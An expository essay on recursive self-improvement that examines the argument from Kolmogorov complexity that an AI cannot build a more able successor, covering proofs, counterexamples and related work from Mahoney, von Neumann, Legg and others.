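# Can an AI Build a System More Complex Than Itself? The Argument from Algorithmic Complexity and the Evidence

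## The argument and what "complexity" means in it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes a better successor, which makes a better one, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the mid-1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they do, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers have since built systems that do parts of this. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) sort them by what the system changes: the text it works from, its store of memories and skills, its numerical parameters, or the code around it. They judge that no deployed system has yet convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

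Some writers argue that no AI will ever build a system more complex than itself, however far engineering advances. Their argument rests on algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. This measure is also called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The argument has three premises.

1. A program cannot output anything of greater algorithmic complexity than itself.
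2. The people who design an AI fix its algorithmic complexity.
3. A more able system must have greater algorithmic complexity than a less able one.

Conclusion: an AI cannot build a successor more able than itself.

"Able" refers to how well a system does its tasks within a given time and amount of computation. Suppose that a program P writes a program Q that is more able than P. Premise 3 then implies that Q is more complex than P, which premise 1 rules out. Premise 2 covers the time between the designers finishing P and P writing Q. If P could gain complexity from elsewhere during that time, both P and Q might end up more complex than the program the designers finished. Some versions of the argument replace premise 2 with the stipulation that the system receives no information from outside, which has the same effect.

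### Programs, weights and data

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. In the theory, the computer is usually a Turing machine, an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape one square at a time. It is very slow, but with enough time it can compute anything that a real computer can.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, for which it is less obvious what "the program" is. People write the architecture (the arrangement of operations in the network), a training program, and an objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. The training program then uses training data, such as text, images or records of games, to adjust the network's weights. These are the numbers that determine what the network does with an input, and nobody writes them by hand. "Designers' code" will mean the architecture,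 training program and objective, without the data.

The weights take up far more space than the code. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion weights, with each weight stored at 1.9 bits or more, so even the smallest file must be at least about 1.5 billion bits. Ten thousand lines of code, at forty characters a line, take about three million bits. For trained systems, Premise 2 therefore leaves open how much of the information in the weights comes from the designers and how much from the data, a question that did not arise for the hand-written programs of earlier decades. We can't tell from the file sizes, because a long file may have a very short description.

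### Algorithmic complexity

Two strings of the same length can differ greatly in complexity. One line of code, "print 0 a million times", produces a string of a million zeros, so that string has a complexity of only a few hundred bits. Another million-bit string records a million flips of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program that prints it is much shorter than one that stores the whole string and copies it out, so its complexity is about a million bits.

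The coin flips resist compression because there are too few short programs to print every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are more than 20 bits shorter than these strings, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits.

Zenil and colleagues give the usual definition, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. K(x) depends slightly on the choice of U, because a string may have a shorter program in one programming language than in another. The difference is never more than the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every string, so mathematicians state results about K(x) up to an additive constant. No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. Finding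 a short program for an object shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't rule out that one exists.

The definition does not depend on running time or usefulness. A program that takes a century to print its string counts the same as an equally long one that takes a second. The record of coin flips, though useless, has about the highest complexity that a string of its length can have. The string x can itself be the text of a program, which is how the definition applies to an AI that writes another AI.

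### Who has made the argument

Mahoney (2008) stated premise 1 in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, a forum for discussing superhuman AI, on 15 June 2008. He asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning a simulated world in which agents raise their own intelligence. He excluded agents that change at random and are then selected by an external fitness function, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve.

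He then listed four arguments on each side. In favour, he wrote that people improve themselves through schooling and practice, that computers would match the brain's computing power within decades, that making a machine more intelligent should just be a hardware upgrade, and that evolution had used only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains able to learn 10⁹ bits. He inferred from the last point that people are not cognitively barred from understanding their own code. His first argument against was that "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." The others were that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart, that no test exists for IQs above 200, and that he knew of no model of self-improvement that did not work by evolution.

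Mahoney did not state premises 2 and 3. His ban on outside information serves as premise 2, but readers have to supply premise 3 before his sentence about Turing machines counts against self-improvement. He presented the argument as one of eight considerations in a post that ended with a question, not as a proof. Other list members soon corrected his wording. Peter de Blanc described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number each time, so that some copy must eventually be more complex than its parent. McCabe (2008) agreed but noted that a theorem still limits the excess to a small constant. On 14 September 2008, Mahoney told the list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper that tried to define the term rigorously.

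The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy brought the claim from the mailing list into the research literature. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a long survey of obstacles to self-improvement, Yampolskiy (2015) reports the argument in one sentence, citing Mahoney's post. He lists it alongside physical limits on computation, problems that no program can solve, and the difficulty of testing for intelligence above one's own. He repeats the sentence in a shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Elsewhere in the survey, he assumes Premise 3 almost in passing when he says it is an open problem whether a system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", since "and so" implies that a more capable system must be more complex.

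Yampolskiy also describes a related argument that does not use description length. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and can. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting could be part of its solution, and it could solve the problem all along. This resembles the second item on Mahoney's list. The argument compares abilities directly, so it needs no premise about complexity, but under it anything a successor does counts as something its maker could already do. Yampolskiy left the matter open and expected the debate to continue until someone found an insurmountable obstacle or built a working example.

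*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length the fullest version of the argument, by the Twitter user atroyn. atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from available information. Every program that makes predictions has some complexity k, the length of the shortest string that expresses it. Predicting more of the world more accurately means expressing more of the world's complexity, so a more intelligent program p₂ must have a larger k than a less intelligent p₁. To improve itself, p₁ would have to output a p₂ with k₂ greater than k₁, and atroyn takes this to be a contradiction.

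The new part here is a reason for premise 3. If some simpler program predicted the world as well as p₁ does, atroyn writes, then k₁ would not have been the minimal expression of intelligence at that level. This assumes that p₁ is the shortest program with its degree of accuracy. Commenters under the post disagreed about whether atroyn had intended that assumption or made it by accident.

Related arguments are still appearing, with different conclusions. Zenil and colleagues start from theorems on the non-growth of information, under which processing cannot add unlimited algorithmic information that was missing from the inputs. They infer that a model that only learns to reproduce its own output has no way to improve, and that it needs some process for proposing changes and checking them against a standard other than that output. They do not infer that an AI can never build a better successor.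 The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) pairs their result with one from computability theory, which holds that a system revising itself internally a finite number of times stays within its current computational layer.

### Older relatives

Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The engine was a mechanical general-purpose computer that Babbage designed but never completed. Her claim is close to premise 2, but it includes no measure of complexity. Turing answered her in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people who think machines cannot surprise them must assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. He also proposed building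 a "child machine" and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case most of what the grown machine knew would come from its teachers.

John von Neumann came closer to premise 1 in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He observed that if an automaton A can produce an automaton B, then A must in some way have contained a complete description of B and the means of reading that description and acting on it. We would therefore expect offspring to be less complicated than their parents. Yet organisms reproduce without any loss of complexity, and over long periods of evolution their complexity has even increased.

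Von Neumann solved this by separating the builder from its instructions. He imagined a general constructor floating in a reservoir of spare parts, which assembles whatever its instructions describe. It can build things larger and more complex than itself because the instructions grow with the thing to be built. A second device copies instructions without interpreting them. A control unit has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the instructions, and inserts the copy into the machine. Given a description of all three devices, the combination builds a replica of itself, including the instructions. Von Neumann later added that below some critical size, automata can make only simpler ones, while above it they can make others more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues pattern their hypothesis about language models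 on this threshold.

The "bootstrap fallacy" is a more recent label with a different basis. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes it as a dictum with a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science, which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. The dictum was supported by decades of learning programs that made progress and then stalled. The usual examples are Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thinks came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. He adds an argument from inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that any learner needs. Stronger assumptions make a learner faster but narrow the range of things it can learn.

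Hall himself rejected the dictum. Individual people hit limits, but he saw no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn in the long run, and a machine with human-level intelligence could be multiplied into such a community. The dictum is in one respect weaker than the conclusion of the numbered argument. It allows a program to improve for a while, though not without limit, whereas the numbered argument rules out even one better successor.

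### Three senses of "complex"

In these texts, "complex" may mean that even a thing's shortest description is long (high algorithmic complexity), that the thing has many interacting parts, or that it can do difficult things.

The Mandelbrot set shows how far the first two can diverge. It is a set of points in the plane defined by a simple rule. For each point c, the rule starts with zero, squares it and adds c, then keeps doing the same to each result; c belongs to the set if the numbers never grow without limit. A picture of the set looks enormously intricate, showing spirals and filaments with smaller ones inside them at every magnification, but a program of a few lines can draw it. In his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, uses the example to point out that a single swirl can have greater algorithmic complexity than the entire set, because its description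 must also specify where to look. He says the same of the universe, which might take only some 500 bits to describe, the length of its physical laws, while Earth alone would take far more.

Von Neumann's own usage shows how easily the senses can be confused. He defined "complication" as "the potentiality to do things", which is ability, in a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, but he stated the threshold as a number of elementary parts. Zhang and colleagues propose the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton as a modern measure of that threshold, though they do not assume that any single number captures the complexity of a language model. In the numbered argument, premise 1 uses the first sense, and premise 3 links the first sense to the third. Premise 1 would be false if it used the second sense, since a few lines of code can draw the Mandelbrot set.

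Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, so the evidence for it is a proof and the exact conditions under which the proof holds. Premise 2 is about where the contents of a trained system come from, so the relevant evidence comes from experiments that let outside information into a training loop or keep it out. The evidence on premise 3 is partly mathematical (short programs that do well and long ones that do badly) and partly experimental (automated searches for better learning algorithms). The conclusion can also be tested directly against the record of what AI systems have contributed to the design of their successors.

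## Mathematical proof: what a program without input cannot do

Mahoney's sentence about Turing machines comes close to a true theorem, which McCabe put into words: the complexity of a computable function's output cannot exceed the complexity of the function, plus the complexity of its input, plus a small constant. In symbols, if a program p with input x outputs q, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

Mahoney's wording leaves out both x and c. Leaving out c makes the sentence slightly false. Leaving out x is more serious, because almost every working AI system has input.

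### The proof

The length of any program that prints q is an upper limit on K(q), so the proof only requires constructing one such program and counting its bits.

1. Take the shortest program that prints the text of p. Its length is K(p), by definition.
2. Take the shortest program that prints x. Its length is K(x).
3. Write a short routine r that runs the program from step 1 to recover p, runs the program from step 2 to recover x, then runs p on x and prints the output.
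4. Put r in front of the other two. The combined program prints q, and its length is |r| + K(p) + K(x).

Setting c = |r| gives the theorem. The routine must detect where one program stops and the next begins. Mathematicians usually ensure this by allowing only self-delimiting programs, whose text marks where they end, and Zenil and colleagues define K this way.

The constant c is thus the length of one piece of code, r, which is the same whether p is a pocket calculator or a language model. In a programming language that has a command for running text as code, r takes a line or two. On a bare Turing machine, r would have to include an interpreter, which might take hundreds or thousands of bits. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* uses a slightly different version, in which K(p) is the length of the shortest program that behaves as p does,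 even if its text is different. The constant then covers a routine that simulates p and then runs its output.

When p has no input, the theorem reduces to K(q) ≤ K(p) + c.

### De Blanc's counterexample

The copying machine that Peter de Blanc described on 22 June 2008 shows that c cannot be dropped. Machine 1 makes machine 2, which differs only in its model number. Machine 2 makes machine 3, and so on without end. Let K be the complexity of machine 1.

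There are fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ programs of at most K bits, and each prints at most one machine, so only finitely many machines have complexity K or less. The family contains infinitely many different machines, so at least one must have complexity greater than K. Let machine N be the first that does. Machine 1 has complexity exactly K, so machine N comes later in the family and was made by machine N−1. Machine N−1 has complexity K or less and outputs a machine of complexity greater than K.

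The trick depends on a program being longer than its shortest description. Machine N−1 stores its model number in full, so its text can be longer than the shortest program that would print it. Machine N−1 is itself a program that prints machine N without input, so K of machine N can't exceed the length of machine N−1. Mahoney's sentence would be exactly true if it compared the successor's shortest description with the maker's full length.

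Complexity also goes up and down along the series, though its highest value so far slowly climbs. The number 10¹² has a very short description (a one followed by twelve zeros), while most numbers of similar size can't be described much more briefly than by writing out their digits. Machine 10¹² is therefore simpler than most of the machines before it.

atroyn took k₂ > k₁ to be a contradiction, and de Blanc's machine shows that it isn't one. A difference of a few bits has no absolute meaning anyway, since K depends slightly on the choice of universal machine, and a different choice could reverse the order of two programs. The numbered argument can survive this, but only with changes to two of its premises. Premise 1 must become "a program without input cannot output anything more than c bits more complex than itself". Premise 3 must then become stronger to match: a more able system would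 have to exceed a less able one by more than c bits, not merely by some amount.

### Many generations

Applying the theorem once per generation limits the complexity of the nth program to K(p₁) + (n−1)c. Because this limit rises by c bits with each generation, it doesn't rule out a long enough series reaching any level of complexity. A better proof gives a much lower limit.

Suppose that a seed program p₁ outputs p₂, which outputs p₃, and so on, all without input. To reconstruct pₙ, we need only the seed and the number n. One fixed routine runs the seed, treats the output as a program, runs that, and continues until it reaches the nth. Hence

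K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₁) + K(n) + c′

where c′ is the length of that routine. It makes no difference how thoroughly each program rewrites its successor, or whether any of the original code survives. The seed already determines the whole series, and the only extra information in pₙ is how far along it stands.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. A self-delimiting description must also mark where the number ends, which adds roughly 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. The right-hand column below uses the Elias delta code, a standard self-delimiting code, and leaves out the constant c′.

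| Generations | Binary digits of n | Most bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10 | 16 |
| 10⁶ | 20 | 28 |
| 10¹² | 40 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 92 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 349 |

A seed of one million bits therefore reaches at most about 1,000,050 bits, plus c′, after 10¹² generations, which would take nearly 32,000 years at one generation per second. Gaining a thousand bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, would take about 2⁹⁸⁰ generations, a number with almost 300 digits.

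The limit is logarithmic because a program can reach complex objects only by running for an enormously long time. A few lines of code can list every possible string in order of length, and that list eventually includes the text of every program, however complex. But if a program is a million bits long, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings come before it, so stating its position in the list takes about a million bits, as many as writing out the program itself.

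### Mahoney's model of self-improving programs

In a 2008 draft paper, Mahoney derived the same rate of growth from a formal definition of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function G that assigns a score to every natural number. Any text can be coded as a natural number, so G can score a program's output. P(t) is the output of program P given the time limit t as input, or 0 if P has not finished within t steps. P has goal G if, beyond some time limit, more time never lowers its score and the score has no maximum.

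A program Q improves on P if both have goal G, Q outscores P at some time limit, and P never retakes the lead at a longer one. (As printed in Yampolskiy, the last condition contradicts the one before it; this version is the natural correction.) An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney reserves the input −1 as a request for a successor. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it begins an improving sequence in which each program, given −1, outputs the next.

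Mahoney proved that the complexity of Pₙ is O(log n), meaning that for large n it is at most a constant multiple of log n. This holds because P₁ and n determine Pₙ. Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving systems could gain very little knowledge in practice, even if they are possible in theory.

That conclusion holds if "knowledge" means bits that nobody could derive from the seed, but the improvement need not be small by Mahoney's own standard. Take a program numbered i that prints t + i when given t, and prints a copy of itself numbered i + 1 when given −1. Let the score of a number be the number itself. At every time limit long enough for both programs to finish, each generation outscores the one before it, so the series meets the definition. This is de Blanc's machine with the model number added to the output. Nobody would call it intelligent, but its scores improve in every generation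 while its complexity grows only as log n.

A list member named Denis objected to Mahoney's definition, arguing that self-rewriting is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. He gave the example of the standard recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program's list of pending moves changes constantly and could pass for a program that rewrites itself, but the actual program stays the same. On 16 September 2008, Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program with a goal whose output would improve with more time. This is also why the logarithmic limit holds, since a thousand generations of rewriting are, seen from outside, one program running for longer.

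### Random bits and outside input

The limit applies only to a closed system, which receives no data, measurements or random numbers from outside after it starts. Any such input counts as x in the theorem and can raise the complexity of the output by up to K(x).

A program can most easily produce something more complex than itself by adding random bits. Suppose a program with a complexity of one million bits copies itself and attaches the results of a million coin flips to the copy. The copy almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, but the added bits are noise and the copy does exactly what the original did.

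Most software, however, replaces coin flips with a pseudo-random generator, a short program that expands a small starting number, its seed, into a long stream that looks random. The stream can run to billions of bits, but its complexity is at most that of the generator, the seed and the length of the stream combined. If a chess program learns only by playing itself, takes its random choices from such a generator and does its arithmetic the same way every time, the code, the rules of chess, the seed and the number of games determine all of its final weights. The weights may fill billions of bits, but their algorithmic complexity is at most a few million bits.

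Random changes are more useful when something selects among them. If a program makes a thousand random variants of itself and an outside test picks the best one, identifying that variant takes about ten bits, so the test supplies at most about ten bits of information. If the program contains the test and can compute the result itself, the selection adds no information.

Data from outside can add far more complexity. Suppose the million-bit program reads a gigabyte (eight billion bits) of text whose shortest description is two billion bits long. If the program stores the text, its complexity can rise about two-thousandfold. The increase depends on how much of the input is new. A second copy of the same text would add almost nothing, and so would a billion digits of π, because a short program can compute them. McCabe remarked that the input to any real-world device has a huge complexity, which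 makes "the whole issue" moot.

He was right about devices with sensors or a network connection, but Mahoney's question had excluded outside information. In his message of 16 September, Mahoney therefore did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as self-improvement. With that restriction, premise 1 is very nearly true, but the argument no longer applies to an AI that trains its successor on newly collected data.

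### Information about an outside thing

Random bits raise K(q) without telling a program anything, so K(q) is a poor measure of what a program has learned. A different measure is mutual information, written I(M;Y), which is the average number of bits that Y reveals about M. It obeys a stricter law, the data-processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues state it for a learner that is trying to find out about an unknown mechanism M:

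I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B)

D stands for the learner's observations, B for its background information, and Y for its output. The learner may use its own random numbers, as long as these have no further connection with M.

Suppose that a machine has a fault in one of eight parts, all equally likely. Naming the faulty part takes three bits. A test that shows which half of the machine contains the fault gives one bit. Without another test, a program's output can't carry more than one bit about the fault, no matter how long it analyses the result or how many random numbers it uses, and its best guess has a one in four chance of being right.

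Leonid Levin proved versions of this inequality, called non-growth results, that apply to individual objects rather than to averages over many cases. The algorithmic information that x carries about y is the number of bits that knowing x saves in describing y. Running a fixed program on x can increase this information by little more than the program's length. If the program also flips coins, it may gain information about y by luck, but the chance of gaining k bits is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. For example, a program has about a one in a million chance of guessing the first twenty bits of someone's secret key.

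These results set an upper limit on what a program's output can reveal, and a program may fall well short of it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of n entries, all zeros except for a single 1 in an unknown position. The complete list always identifies the position, which amounts to ten bits of information if n is 1,024. A program that checks only half of the entries has an even chance of finding the 1 and getting all ten bits. Otherwise it gets one bit, that the 1 is in the other half. The average is 5.5 bits. Checking more entries raises this average towards ten, although the list stays the same.

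The results also do not prevent a program from working out what its inputs already imply. A large integer determines its own factors, so a program that finds them has added no information in this sense, even if the calculation is hard. The inequality limits what a program can learn about facts that its inputs leave open, such as which part of a machine has failed.

### The description length of a whole series

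Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, apply algorithmic complexity to an entire line of successors. They model each stage as a formal system, meaning a language with axioms and rules of proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic contains sentences it can neither prove nor refute. In their model, each successor settles at least one such sentence that its predecessor could not. A successor may still be simpler than its predecessor, for instance because it states the same content more compactly, so they measure the complexity of Hₙ, the complete history of systems from F₀ to Fₙ.

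Their claim is that K(Hₙ) grows at least in proportion to n. They assume that, even for someone who knows the whole history so far, describing the next system takes at least d + γ log₂ n bits. Here d is some positive number, and γ is a constant from the rule for adding complexities. Adding one system to the history costs at most γ log₂ n bits in overlap, so every step leaves a net gain of at least d bits. After n steps,

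K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + dn

A fixed program without input cannot generate a history whose complexity grows faster than log n. Hegelich and colleagues conclude that no architecture with a fixed description, transition mechanism and starting point can generate such a history. They also state that connecting a finite number of such agents does not remove the limit. The same reasoning applies because a group of programs that communicate only with each other is a single larger program without input.

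The derivation is sound, but the growth in complexity comes from the assumption. If every successor contains bits that no fixed program could compute from what came before, then no fixed program can produce the series. This is the contrapositive of the logarithmic limit. Hegelich and colleagues note that the result would still hold if new bits appeared only occasionally, as long as the total eventually outgrew 2 log₂ n.

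Three reasons have been offered to expect new bits: a successor settles something its predecessor could not deduce, several different successors are always possible, and the choice responds to newly noticed signals from the environment. The first two are not enough, even together. Suppose we start with a sound system of arithmetic and each successor adds the axiom "my predecessor is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, every successor proves something its predecessor could not, and other axioms were available at each step. Yet a short program prints the entire series, so the complexity of the nth system grows no faster than log n. The third reason depends on input from outside.

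For comparison, the paper includes a closed system, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. According to Hegelich and colleagues, each of its successors adds at most O(log n) bits, given the history before it. The limit therefore applies to a Gödel machine, but the machine may still make every improvement it can prove useful.

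If a program receives no outside input, not even random numbers, its successor's shortest description can be longer than its own by at most a constant. The nth successor's shortest description can be longer than the original program's by at most about log₂ n bits, plus a constant and the small number of bits needed to mark where n ends. These proven limits apply to description length, not to running time or ability.

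## Mathematical argument: whether a limit on description length limits ability

The limits on closed systems rule out a better successor only if premise 3 is true, meaning that a more able system always has a longer shortest description than a less able one. The best support for premise 3 comes from tasks that require a program to handle every case up to some level of complexity. For some of these tasks, we can prove that the program must be about as complex as the hardest case.

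### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine from a program's text whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. A solver might still be right about every program up to N bits long, but its own complexity limits N. Suppose the solver's shortest description has k bits. We can write a program d that contains this description and applies the solver to d's own text. If the solver outputs "stops", d loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", d stops. The solver is wrong about d, which is only a fixed number of bits longer than the solver's description. So N can't exceed k by more than a constant.

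In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the case against self-improvement from this result. The argument is that a closed system cannot raise its own complexity, so it cannot raise the limit on N and needs outside information to solve the halting problem for ever longer programs. He accepts the theorem but calls the inference from it a non sequitur. A system needs a complexity of about N to solve every case up to N bits, but that complexity is not sufficient, since attaching coin flips to a program makes it more complex but no more able.

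The limit is also far above what real programs achieve. Yudkowsky writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. A closed system that starts well below its limit could therefore improve for a long time before the limit mattered.

He also doubts that outside information would help much with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every possible sensory input of a given length and work out its own reaction to each one, so no proof it received from outside would be new to it. The exception would be a system built to trust, without checking, a light in the sky that happened to flash the right answers. Outside information is essential for learning which part of a machine has failed, but the halting problem is a poor illustration of that need.

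### Predicting every sequence up to a given complexity

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved a similar result for prediction, which is closer to what atroyn meant by intelligence. In his model, a predictor with unlimited time, memory and data reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next symbol. It "can learn to predict" a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

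Every predictor fails on some sequence. To construct one, make the first symbol the opposite of the predictor's first guess, the second symbol the opposite of its second guess, and so on. For example, take a predictor that starts by guessing 0 and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw. It gets every symbol of 101010… wrong. A program can print the opposite sequence by running the predictor p and reversing each guess, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. Hence

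K(p) > n − c

Legg also showed that about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough. His predictor has one number built in: h, the number of programs up to n bits long that print forever. It runs all programs up to n bits long in parallel until h of them have printed far enough, then follows one whose output matches the data so far. Writing down h takes about n bits, and no program can compute h for every n. Here a longer description does increase ability, because the extra bits encode h, which the predictor needs.

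Legg concluded that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors", and he extended this to systems that learn from rewards, since they also have to predict. If intelligence is prediction, this comes close to premise 3. But the theorem only covers predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if it begins with a billion random bits. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that repeats a block, however complex the block. Neither can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity, so the theorem doesn't show that the better one must be more complex by any particular amount.

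Sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After reading n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those that have reproduced the data, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. Computing the hundredth symbol of a sequence it cannot learn may take more than 10³⁰ steps. Legg adds that any faster-growing computable function could replace 2ⁿ. The short predictor is far too slow to be practical, but its running time does not affect its description length.

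We might try to repair premise 3 by counting running time as part of complexity. Legg says his theorem still holds after this change, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. However, premise 1 becomes false. Suppose we define the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it within a million steps. A short program with no input can run every program of fewer than 100,000 bits for a million steps each, then print the first 100,000-bit string that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are more 100,000-bit strings than shorter programs. Under the new definition, this string is far more complex than the program that printed it. The program takes an enormous amount of time to produce the string, and the original definition doesn't count running time.

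### Longer programs that predict worse

Critics of atroyn's argument also attacked premise 3 with programs that are more complex but less able. Their example of an ideal predictor was Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program, gives shorter ones more weight, discards those that the data contradict, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry this out exactly, but the definition is short, and so is a scheme for approximating it. A full description of a poorer predictor must specify its departures from the ideal. If we take a good predictor and make it wrong on a million randomly chosen inputs, its shortest description grows while its predictions get worse.

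A ball thrown on the Moon is a more ordinary example. One program stores a table of a hundred measurements of the ball's height and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting height, the upward speed and the strength of lunar gravity, and computes a parabola. At 32 bits per number, the table takes 6,400 bits, since each measurement needs a time and a height, while the parabola takes 96 bits plus a line of code. Much of the table might compress, but not the random measurement errors in its last digits. The parabola is more accurate between the measurements and also predicts the rest of the flight.

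A limited version of premise 3 is true of programs that are already the shortest for their level of accuracy, and some readers thought atroyn was assuming such a program. If p₁ is the shortest program with an error of at most E, then any program with a smaller error also has an error of at most E, so it can't be shorter than p₁. But a system that people write and train is very unlikely to be the shortest for its accuracy, and nobody could confirm that it was, because no algorithm computes K. Any other system may have a successor that is both shorter and more accurate. Even the shortest program could improve, in every practical sense, while computing its predictions.

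### The same description after more computation

The definition of K ignores running time, as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, illustrates. Critics of atroyn compared AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The source code is the same apart from the few characters that set the number of games, so the algorithmic complexity is almost the same too. Yet the second version is better at Go in practice. The first could in principle play just as well by completing the missing games before its first move, but at one second per game that would take about three trillion years.

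An AI could therefore produce a more able system by doing work that its code and data already make possible. It might derive consequences of what it has stored, or rewrite its slowest routines. It might also start a million cooperating copies of itself, which adds to the description length about twenty bits for the number of copies and a few lines of code to coordinate them.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure, logical depth, that does count the computation. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, names it as one of two noteworthy attempts to fix a defect in algorithmic complexity, namely that it ranks random sequences above a tree, a person or the sequence of prime numbers. The depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one, for a small s chosen in advance. A million zeros are shallow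 because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, since their shortest program copies them out. The weights that result from 10²⁰ games are probably deep, because their description is short and we know of no quick way to compute the weights from it.

Bennett also proved that a fast, short process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Depth comes only from long computation, but unlike algorithmic complexity, it can keep growing in a system without outside input.

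Yudkowsky takes this to an extreme in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation that spans galaxies and works on mathematics for trillions of years. The civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. The programmer is far more complex, since specifying one particular human brain takes many more bits, but few people would call the programmer more able than the civilisation. The example depends on unlimited computing power, so it refutes premise 3 as a matter of logic but doesn't show how much a real system could gain in this way.

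### What a program can find out within a budget

The example from Zenil and colleagues of a program that looks for the single 1 in a list makes the same point with finite numbers. If the program checks b of the n entries, the average information it obtains about the position of the 1 is

I = log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

The first term is the uncertainty at the start. With probability (n − b)/n, the program doesn't find the 1, and log₂(n − b) bits of uncertainty remain. For 1,024 entries, the formula gives these values:

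| Entries checked | Average bits obtained, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 5.5 |
| 768 | 8.0 |
| 1,023 | 10.0 |

After 1,023 checks the program knows the answer even if it has not seen the 1, because only one position is left.

Suppose a program that checks 512 entries per second writes a successor that drops a redundant instruction and checks 1,024. In one second on the same list, the successor obtains all ten bits and the original program obtains 5.5 on average, even though the successor's code might be shorter.

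Zenil and colleagues generalise this to accessible information, the most that any procedure within a budget b can extract from fixed evidence about the thing it is studying. Accessible information never falls as the budget grows, but it cannot exceed the total information in the evidence. They argue that the data-processing inequality does not determine which of two learners with the same evidence will discover more, because it sets the same limit for both. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a related measure, *epiplexity*, of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to such an observer, including the output of a pseudo-random generator. Under this measure, computation can create information, and training a model to predict data can produce a more complex program than the process that generated the data. This does not contradict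 the theorems about K, which assume unlimited computation.

### Universal search and the Gödel machine

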